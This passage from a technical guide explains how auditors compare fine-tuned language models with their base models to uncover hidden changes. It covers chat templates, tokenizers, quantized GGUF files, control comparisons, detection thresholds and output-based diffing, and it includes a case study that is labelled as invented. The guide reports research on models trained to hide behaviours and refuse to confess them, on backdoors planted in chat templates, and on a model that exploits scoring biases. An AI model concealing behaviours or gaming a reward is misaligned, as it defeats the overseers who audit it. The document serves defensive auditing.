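A few such tokens can dominate an average. Suppose ordinary activations have length 1, and the base and the fine-tune agree on them with a cosine similarity of 0.96. The squared difference is then $2(1 - 0.96) = 0.08$ per token, or about 40 over 499 tokens. If the auditor forgets the start token for the fine-tune only, the first word has the extreme activation instead, with length 30. Comparing that word across the two models adds about 900, which is about 96% of the total squared difference.

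This can easily look like something the fine-tune learned, and it would recur in every text. A diff-SAE would use latents for the first word, and a ranking of latents by average shift would probably put one of them near the top. Later activations would shift too, because models often attend heavily to the start token. The problem especially affects the method described earlier that averages the difference over the first five tokens.

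The opposite mistake, a doubled start token, is just as easy to make. Some templates write the start token into the text, and the tokenizer then adds another when it encodes that text. If this happens for only one of the models, all its later tokens are shifted by one position relative to the other model's, and it also receives a sequence that was rare in its training.

The auditor can catch both errors by printing the first twenty or so token IDs for each model and counting the start markers. It also helps to plot the activation norm by position and exclude positions where it is extreme. But the auditor should report the remaining template tokens as a separate group instead of discarding them, since many chat-specific latents are active on them.

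### Separating the effect of format from the effect of training

If a fine-tune started from a chat model and kept its template, both models were trained on the same format and can be compared in the usual way. Comparing a chat model with the raw pretrained model it was trained from is harder, because no format suits both.

Putting the chat template around both inputs may give the base model tokens it cannot use. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish on chat-formatted prompts. Using plain text for both models takes the chat model out of the format it was trained on, and may switch off the behaviour under audit. Giving each model its native format avoids both problems, but then the prompt format differs as well as the model. *Steering grids* had to do this, and found that the rate of the word "philosophy" in answers to introspective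 prompts rose from under 9% in the base model to 34% in the chat model. It acknowledges that this difference combines the effects of training and the template.

The solution is to run each model in each format, which gives four measurements. Let $y$ be any quantity of interest, such as the average strength of a latent. The difference between the models in their native formats can be split in two ways:

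$$y_{\text{ft,chat}} - y_{\text{base,plain}} = \underbrace{(y_{\text{ft,plain}} - y_{\text{base,plain}})}_{T_{\text{plain}}} + \underbrace{(y_{\text{ft,chat}} - y_{\text{ft,plain}})}_{F_{\text{ft}}}$$

$$y_{\text{ft,chat}} - y_{\text{base,plain}} = \underbrace{(y_{\text{base,chat}} - y_{\text{base,plain}})}_{F_{\text{base}}} + \underbrace{(y_{\text{ft,chat}} - y_{\text{base,chat}})}_{T_{\text{chat}}}$$

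$T$ is the effect of training, measured in one format, and $F$ is the effect of the format, measured in one model. Neither split has a better claim than the other, so the usual choice is to average them:

$$y_{\text{ft,chat}} - y_{\text{base,plain}} = \frac{T_{\text{plain}} + T_{\text{chat}}}{2} + \frac{F_{\text{base}} + F_{\text{ft}}}{2}$$

The remaining quantity is the interaction, which shows how far the effect of training depends on the format:

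$$I = T_{\text{chat}} - T_{\text{plain}} = F_{\text{ft}} - F_{\text{base}}$$

Here is an example with made-up strengths for one latent:

| | Plain text | Chat template | Effect of format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tune | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Effect of training | 2 | 6 | |

The native formats differ by 7, with training accounting for 4 and format for 3. The interaction is 4, so training strengthened the latent three times as much with the template as without it. If the interaction were zero, the auditor would measure the same training effect in either format.

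A large interaction can mean that the fine-tune learned a behaviour tied to the template. It can also mean that the base model handles the template poorly, which would make $y_{\text{base,chat}}$ meaningless. To check for this second possibility, the auditor can measure how well the base model predicts the words of a conversation with and without the template. If its predictions are much worse with the template, $T_{\text{plain}}$ is the safer measure of training's effect, though it leaves out anything that appears only in the chat format.

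The same equations work for whole activation vectors, but only at tokens that occur in all four runs, such as the words of the user's message. They also work for a fine-tune that switched from one chat template to another, with the two templates replacing the plain and chat formats.

### What comparisons in several formats have found

The size of the interaction varies a lot between model families. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) ran 13 base and post-trained models in both formats on multiple-choice questions. Every prompt ended with "Answer:", so they could read the model's choice at the same place in both formats. They measured how strongly each model favored its answer by that answer's lead over the runner-up in logits (a lead of one logit makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up).

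For most base models, the template changed the median lead by less than half a logit, but Llama-3.1's lead fell by up to 1.3. The post-trained versions of Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 were about as firm in either format, so their extra firmness comes from training. But the lead of Mistral's instruct version rose from 5–8 logits in plain text to 14–16 with its template, and that of Qwen2.5's rose from 7–10 to 11–12. Taking the middle of each range, the interaction between training and template for Mistral is roughly 8 logits, more than half of its lead in the chat format. If each model had been compared only in its native format, all of this would have appeared to come from training.

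These base models handled a template far better than Qwen3-1.7B-Base did in *Steering grids*, perhaps because choosing one letter is much easier than writing a long answer. But Mistral's base model failed to give a letter in up to a tenth of cases, and OLMo-2's stopped giving letters once the conversation had a second turn. Replacing special tokens with ordinary words doesn't make a format neutral. When Yao and colleagues tried plain speaker labels on OLMo-2's base model, it gave more weight to a professor's claim than to the user's, the reverse of its usual order.

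Sometimes the format changes the size of a result but not its direction. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and chat models on predicting people's decisions in bargaining and other repeated games. When each model received its native format, the base model predicted better in 91% of the valid comparisons. The figure was 83% when both received plain text and 84% when both received the chat template. They reasonably conclude that the advantage comes from the weights, but the mismatch in format made it look somewhat larger.

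Format can also hide an effect. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight pairs of base and instruct models about themselves. A language model judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") or a claim of experience ("I feel").

| Kind of answer | Base, plain | Instruct, plain | Instruct, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

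With each model in its native format (plain text for base models, a chat template for instruct models), claims of experience were 4.5 points less common after training. Training raised the rate by 9.5 points in plain text, and adding the template then lowered it by 14. An auditor who tested the instruct models only in plain text would conclude that training had made such claims more common, although users of the ordinary chat format would almost never see one. Maczan did not run the base models with a template, so the interaction between training and template is unknown.

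The activations showed a similar pattern. Without its template, the instruct model's average middle-layer activation lay 38% of the way along the line from the base model's average to the instruct model's average with the template. However, part of the distance between conditions must come from the different text each one produced. The steering result is stronger evidence. In all three models tested, adding a single direction to the instruct model without its template raised the rate of disclaimers to at least the level the template produces. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the rate rose from 52% to 75%.

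Leaving out the template can still be the right choice when the aim is only to identify a model's relatives. *LLM DNA* (2025), which compares models by their outputs, found that skipping the template improved the detection of related models by 1 to 3%. This gain is smaller than the spread of about 5 points around the paper's accuracy figures, but it appeared with every text encoder tested.

### Added tokens and replaced vocabularies

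A fine-tuner who adds special tokens also adds rows to the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token, and usually to the output matrix. The existing tokens keep their IDs, so the two tokenizers should agree on text without the new tokens, and the comparison can go ahead as usual.

When the text contains a new token, the base model has no vector for it. The auditor can replace the token with ordinary text in both inputs, as in the Llama experiments above, or copy its vector from the fine-tune into the base. Copying keeps the two sequences identical, so any difference in activations comes from the other weights. But the base never trained with that vector, so its response may be hard to interpret.

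Some chat markers are not new to the base model. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model with a dedicated separator token that already appeared in its pretraining data, including in questions and answers. The model's predecessor used newlines and number signs as a separator, which need no new tokens. Using the same template for the base model and the fine-tune is much less of a problem in such cases.

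The size of the embedding matrix is an unreliable sign of added tokens. Software often pads it to a round number, so a larger matrix may contain nothing new. A fine-tuner can also give a meaning to one of the reserved tokens that many vocabularies include, which leaves the size unchanged. Comparing the two vocabularies entry by entry is safer. When comparing weights, the auditor should subtract only the rows that represent the same token in both models.

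Some fine-tuners replace the whole vocabulary, for instance to handle another language more efficiently. The same token ID then stands for different text in each model, so giving both models the same IDs would feed one of them nonsense. The rows of the two embedding matrices no longer correspond by position, but the auditor can match rows whose tokens have identical text. The auditor can still subtract the weights of the layers between the embedding and the unembedding, and the residual stream keeps the same width. Merges that take their tokenizer from only one parent need the same vocabulary check.

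### Aligning tokens by the text they cover

When two tokenizers split a text differently, the auditor can feed both models the same text and pair the activations by the characters they cover. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes a simple procedure. Suppose one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads "198" and then "9":

1. Compare the next token from each model. "1989" and "198" don't match.
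2. Extend the shorter side by one token and compare again. "198" plus "9" gives "1989", so the two windows now match.
3. Keep the activation at the last token of each window, and start again with the text that follows.

The last token is the natural choice because it is the only one at which the model has processed the whole window. In that study's tests on 1,000 texts, this method aligned more than 99% of the material for both pairs of models.

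*SharedSAE* (2026) extends the procedure to four tokenizers at once, those of Qwen3, Llama, OLMo-2 and Gemma. Of 4 million windows, 93% contained only one token from each model, and the two longest had 16 tokens. A fine-tune with a new vocabulary for another language would probably need longer windows, since its tokenizer is meant to split that language differently.

Even a perfect alignment leaves some mismatch. The activation at "9" contains information about the token "9", while the one at "1989" contains information about the whole number, so they would differ even if the models had learned the same things. The auditor can measure how much this matters by repeating the comparison on only the one-token windows. At the rate *SharedSAE* found, that would discard only 7% of the windows.

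Aligning tokens by text also fails for template tokens, because the markers of two templates have no text in common. *SharedSAE* classes special tokens and pure whitespace as non-content. The auditor can instead pair template tokens by function, as *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* does by reading every model at the last token of the user's message and at the turn-end marker that follows. These pairs are less exact, but without them the comparison would leave out the tokens that seem to matter most for how a reply begins.

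### Default system prompts and where templates are stored

A template can also add text that the user didn't type. According to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Dream-7B's tokenizer inserts a system message calling the model a helpful assistant, for both the base and instruct versions. In the example at the start of this section, such a message would add about eleven tokens and move "Hello" from position 4 to position 15. LLaDA-8B, a similar model in the same study, gets no system message.

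The inserted text can change from day to day. The template for SmolLM3, a small open model, adds the current date, the model's knowledge cutoff date and a setting that turns reasoning on or off, as described in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026). An auditor who runs the base on Monday and the fine-tune on Tuesday would give them different tokens. A custom system message can replace all of this text if it contains the template's override command.

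Some chat templates, including Gemma 2's, have no place for a system message. In the *Geometry of Harmfulness* experiments, Llama and Qwen therefore received a long system prompt about safety, while Gemma received none. Any difference in refusals between Gemma and the other two could come from the prompt as well as the models.

On Hugging Face, the template is usually in the `chat_template` field of `tokenizer_config.json` or in a separate `chat_template.jinja` file. A GGUF file stores it in the metadata, typically under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`. As *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out, the GGUF file also holds the weights, and the software that runs the model loads the template automatically. A changed template can therefore alter a model's behaviour without changing the weights, so a comparison of weights would not reveal it.

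The auditor should read both templates, run the same test conversation through each, and compare the resulting lists of token IDs. To measure what training changed, the auditor should save one list and feed it directly to both models, bypassing their templates. To see what users will experience, the auditor should run the fine-tune with its publisher's template, including any default system message.

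## How should an auditor proceed when several obstacles occur at once?

Public models often combine several of these obstacles. The order of the checks matters because each check depends on the ones before it. For example, a mistake about the template or the base model makes every later measurement misleading.

### An invented upload

The following case is realistic, but the case and all its results are invented. A publisher trains two LoRA adapters on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one on customer-service conversations and one on medical questions. The publisher merges both into the base, saves the result as a 4-bit GGUF file and replaces Gemma's template with ChatML. On the model card, the publisher states only that the model belongs to the Gemma 3 family. The auditor has the file and the card but doesn't know about the adapters.

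### Files, template and base

The auditor first records the file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The metadata lists 34 layers and a width of 2,560, which match Gemma 3 4B. A different number of layers would suggest a stacked merge and rule out subtracting activations layer by layer.

The auditor checks the chat template next. If it inserted hidden instructions whenever a message contained a certain phrase, the auditor could report that without examining the weights, but it contains only the usual ChatML markers, which the publisher has assigned to two reserved entries in Gemma's vocabulary. The base model accepts the same token IDs but was never trained on them, so the auditor runs both models with both templates. If the base handles ChatML badly, the audit can't cover changes that appear only with that template.

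To find the base, the auditor compares the fine-tune's normalisation weights with those of each candidate, since GGUF files normally keep these weights at full precision. They match the instruction-tuned model's weights exactly and differ from the pretrained model's. The parent could still be another LoRA fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model, so the auditor can claim only to have found the official model from which the changes began. If two candidates had remained, the auditor would have reported only findings that appeared in the comparisons with both.

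Using the wrong reference model doesn't necessarily hide a narrow change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this on chat models trained to believe false facts. An AI agent identified the training about equally well whether the activation differences were computed against the correct chat model or its pretrained version. The test covered only five sets of facts in two models, and such narrow training leaves unusually strong traces.

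### Parents, precision and dictionary fit

The weight difference has a few singular values well above the rounding noise, which suggests LoRA. But two rank-16 adapters added together can look just like one rank-32 adapter. The auditor searches the publisher's account, finds the customer-service adapter and fits its contribution by least squares. Subtracting that contribution leaves a clear low-rank remainder, which could be a second adapter or later training. The auditor can therefore claim only that the model has one known parent and one unidentified change.

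The auditor can't find a full-precision original of the upload, so they quantize the base with the upload's own scales. Most interpretability software can't read activations from a GGUF file, so the auditor converts both files back to ordinary 16-bit numbers, which preserves the rounding from quantization. On a few test prompts, the converted models should give nearly the same next-token probabilities as the GGUF files do in the usual GGUF software. If they don't, the activations come from a different model than the one people run, and the auditor should fix the mismatch before continuing.

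The auditor then applies the Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for the instruction-tuned model at layer 17. Explained variance is nearly the same for the base, its quantized copy and the upload, but it is a weak test in Gemma 3. The explained ratio is 0.6, so the audit can continue. If it were above 1, the auditor would have to train a diff-SAE or rely on outputs.

The latents for advertising, medical vocabulary and numbered lists have all strengthened noticeably. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses. Fine-tuning can rotate an existing feature's direction, and dictionary methods can't yet distinguish this from a new feature. Finding a feature also doesn't show that the model uses it. The same caution applies to these three latents, even though both models have them.

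### Three control comparisons

The cheapest control compares the base with its own quantized copy. There was no fine-tuning between the two, so any shift comes from rounding.

The second control is a harmless fine-tune made the same way as the upload. In this case, the auditor trains two adapters on ordinary customer-service and medical data, adds them to the base, quantizes the result and uses ChatML. Any latent that changes as much in the control as in the upload is poor evidence that the upload is unusual.

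Researchers can match controls much more closely when they train both models themselves. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests, in the same order and with the same random seed. One model in each pair learned to comply and the other to refuse. The size of the weight change distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 0.74. PEFTGuard, a classifier trained on adapter weights, scored 0.15, which means it usually ranked the refusing model as more harmful.

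TRACE, the paper's own method, measures how closely a weight change resembles the average change in known harmful and harmless models. It scored 0.99, and four to eight reference models of each kind worked nearly as well as 16. But the auditor has to know what kind of harm to look for and train example models with that harm from the same base.

The third control is a fine-tune with a planted behaviour, which shows how often the audit misses something real. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits models for leaked benchmark questions, uses a similar control, fine-tuning a model on 100 randomly chosen questions and leaving out another 100. Fine-tuning often lowers scores generally, so the paper measures how much scores on the leaked questions change relative to scores on the others. The auditor of the invented upload can likewise compare each planted model with a harmless one that differs only in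 the planted examples.

Testing an audit on planted behaviours can overstate how well it works. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with seven techniques and made 96 more by distillation (training one model to imitate another). How easily interpretability tools could read a behaviour depended strongly on the training method, even after accounting for how strongly the model showed that behaviour. Behaviours added during a normal post-training stage, or passed on by distillation, were often harder to read than those added afterwards by ordinary fine-tuning.

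Diluting the training data has a similar effect. In the *Narrow Finetuning* experiments, adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false fact weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. An auditor should therefore plant behaviours in more than one way, mix in ordinary data and report the detection rate for each method.

### Setting the reporting threshold

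Testing each latent separately would produce too many false alarms. If the dictionary has 16,384 latents and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 164 will look suspicious in a harmless model. The auditor should instead record the largest shift of any latent in each harmless control and, as in weight screening, use the highest of these values as the threshold. With 19 controls, that gives a 5% false positive rate. Here are invented results, in arbitrary units:

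| Comparison | Largest shift |
|---|---|
| Base and its quantized copy | 0.8 |
| 19 harmless fine-tunes | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 10 planted behaviours | 7 of 10 above 2.1 |
| Upload: advertising | 2.6 |
| Upload: medical vocabulary | 1.7 |
| Upload: numbered lists | 0.7 |

Only the advertising latent exceeds the threshold of 2.1. The shift in medical vocabulary is too large for rounding to explain but normal for a medical fine-tune, and rounding alone could explain the shift in numbered lists. The auditor still has to steer with the advertising latent before reporting it as a cause of behaviour.

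The audit missed three of the ten planted behaviours. With so few tests, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so finding no other latent above the threshold is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

The auditor should choose the score, test prompts and threshold rule before examining the upload. *CleanScore* fixed its rule for making a claim and recorded hashes of the test questions ahead of a larger audit, which its researchers have not yet run. These steps prevent researchers from adjusting the test after seeing the results.

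Published error rates need careful reading. Kassem and colleagues, for example, count a false positive when a method finds no latent that controls the planted behaviour. That is a missed detection, so an auditor can't use their false positive rates to set a threshold for false alarms.

### Toolkits and test models

aisilab's *Diffing Toolkit* is a copy of an open-source toolkit that Julian Minder and Clément Dumas built for comparing existing pairs of models. It offers nine methods, including averaged activation differences, diff-SAEs and crosscoders, and its tool for amplifying weight differences works only with LoRA. The documentation doesn't mention merges, quantized files or altered templates, so an auditor has to prepare a matched pair first.

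The toolkit also includes an AI agent that can only prompt the two models, as a baseline for the other methods. In the *Narrow Finetuning* tests, the best prompt-only agent identified the broad purpose of 39% of the models with 50 prompts, compared with 91% for an agent given averaged activation differences and five prompts.

AuditBench, the set of models with hidden behaviours described earlier, comes closest to including merges. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter to produce it and a second to stop the model from confessing it, then added the two together. But the second adapter was trained with the first already in place, whereas the invented upload's two adapters were trained separately.

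The set also contains an altered template, though not as a deliberate test. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* found that one of the set's Qwen models used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. In the comments, one of AuditBench's creators explains that they trained the Qwen versions without reasoning, in a new template that lacked the usual markers. The apparent damage therefore probably came from the training format rather than the hidden behaviour.

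Arcadia Alignment also found signs that these models are easier to audit than a real upload would be. Without a system prompt, 15.2% of 18,584 responses from document-trained Qwen models mentioned the fictional AI system or company from their training documents.

Neither the AuditBench paper nor the toolkit's documentation describes any quantized test models. An auditor can make some without new training by quantizing AuditBench models. For the Gemma upload, the auditor could fine-tune Gemma 3 4B on AuditBench's published training data to give it the same behaviours.

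A released SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, also tested on AuditBench, gave an AI auditor little help overall. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, however, it raised the auditor's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The auditor had only the fine-tune's latents, not the base's, so the experiment doesn't show how well comparing the two models would have worked.

### Comparing outputs alone

If the base is missing or the dictionary doesn't fit, the auditor can still compare what the models write. In February 2026, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave each pair of models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

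In the first method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tune gives shorter answers". The second method passed the answers through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find latents that were active more often on one model's answers. A language model then turned these latents into hypotheses.

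An AI judge tested the hypotheses on another 500 prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge saw a difference of the kind described. Accuracy is how often that difference was in the predicted direction. These are similar findings from the two methods:

| Finding | Language model: accuracy, frequency | SAE: accuracy, frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen fine-tune gives harmful advice | 100%, 3.4% | 96.5%, 17.2% |
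| Gemma fine-tune gives shorter answers | 97.3%, 83.0% | 96.3%, 32.7% |
| Newer Gemini version uses more tables | 96.5%, 11.4% | 95.7%, 9.2% |

Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods on the two fine-tunes. On the Gemini versions, it was 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the SAE method. The language model tended to describe general behaviour, while the SAE method often picked out particular words or symbols. The simpler language-model method is therefore a reasonable first choice. But both methods use only the models' answers, so the study doesn't show that comparing outputs is as good as comparing activations.

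Researchers had trained the Gemma model to assume that the user is a woman, and both methods missed this. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it. Even when Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of those prompts from both models, the assumption appeared less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between the models.

Rare triggers are even harder to detect. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, that chance rises to 99%. Sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't help if none of those prompts contains the trigger.

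Better prompts can help with behaviours that don't need a secret trigger. On AuditBench, an agent with ordinary chat access identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% when the agent had a tool that generated many varied openings for the model to continue without chat formatting. The gains were mostly on models trained on documents. On the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

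An auditor who can see the logits (the scores for every possible next token) can also detect changes too small to affect which token is chosen. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models on ordinary web text and find the tokens that fine-tuning most often makes more likely. The models don't need matching layers, but they must share a tokenizer.

They tried it on the model trained to exploit 52 biases in a scoring system and found tokens related to at least a third of them. For example, "chocolate" pointed to a bias towards recipes with chocolate. Other clues were much vaguer, and an auditor would hardly guess from "math" that the model had a bias towards reassuring users that mathematics is difficult. The choice of text also mattered, since a bias about colour words in Spanish appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

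Without a base model, an auditor can compare the upload with and without a system prompt that asks for safe behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that amplifying the difference in logits still exposes hidden behaviours when the comparison is made this way.

### What the audit report should state

A reader should be able to repeat the comparison and see where it stopped. For the invented upload, the report would include these entries:

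| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Files | GGUF file name, hash, repository version and download date |
| Reference | Instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, with its version and hashes; matched by normalisation weights |
| Template | Full text of the ChatML and Gemma templates, with token IDs for every test prompt |
| Precision | 4-bit upload and base, with the same scales; both converted to 16 bits to run |
| Dictionary | Exact file and hash; layer 17; explained variance for all three models; explained ratio 0.6 |
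| Controls | One quantized base, 19 harmless fine-tunes and 10 planted behaviours; threshold 2.1; 7 of 10 detected |
| Not compared | The unidentified parent, all layers except 17 and any behaviour whose trigger was absent from the test text |

If steering confirms the advertising latent's effect, the auditor can report that the latent is stronger in this file than in the quantized base and that it makes the model promote products. The auditor can't say which adapter strengthened it or whether the publisher intended this.
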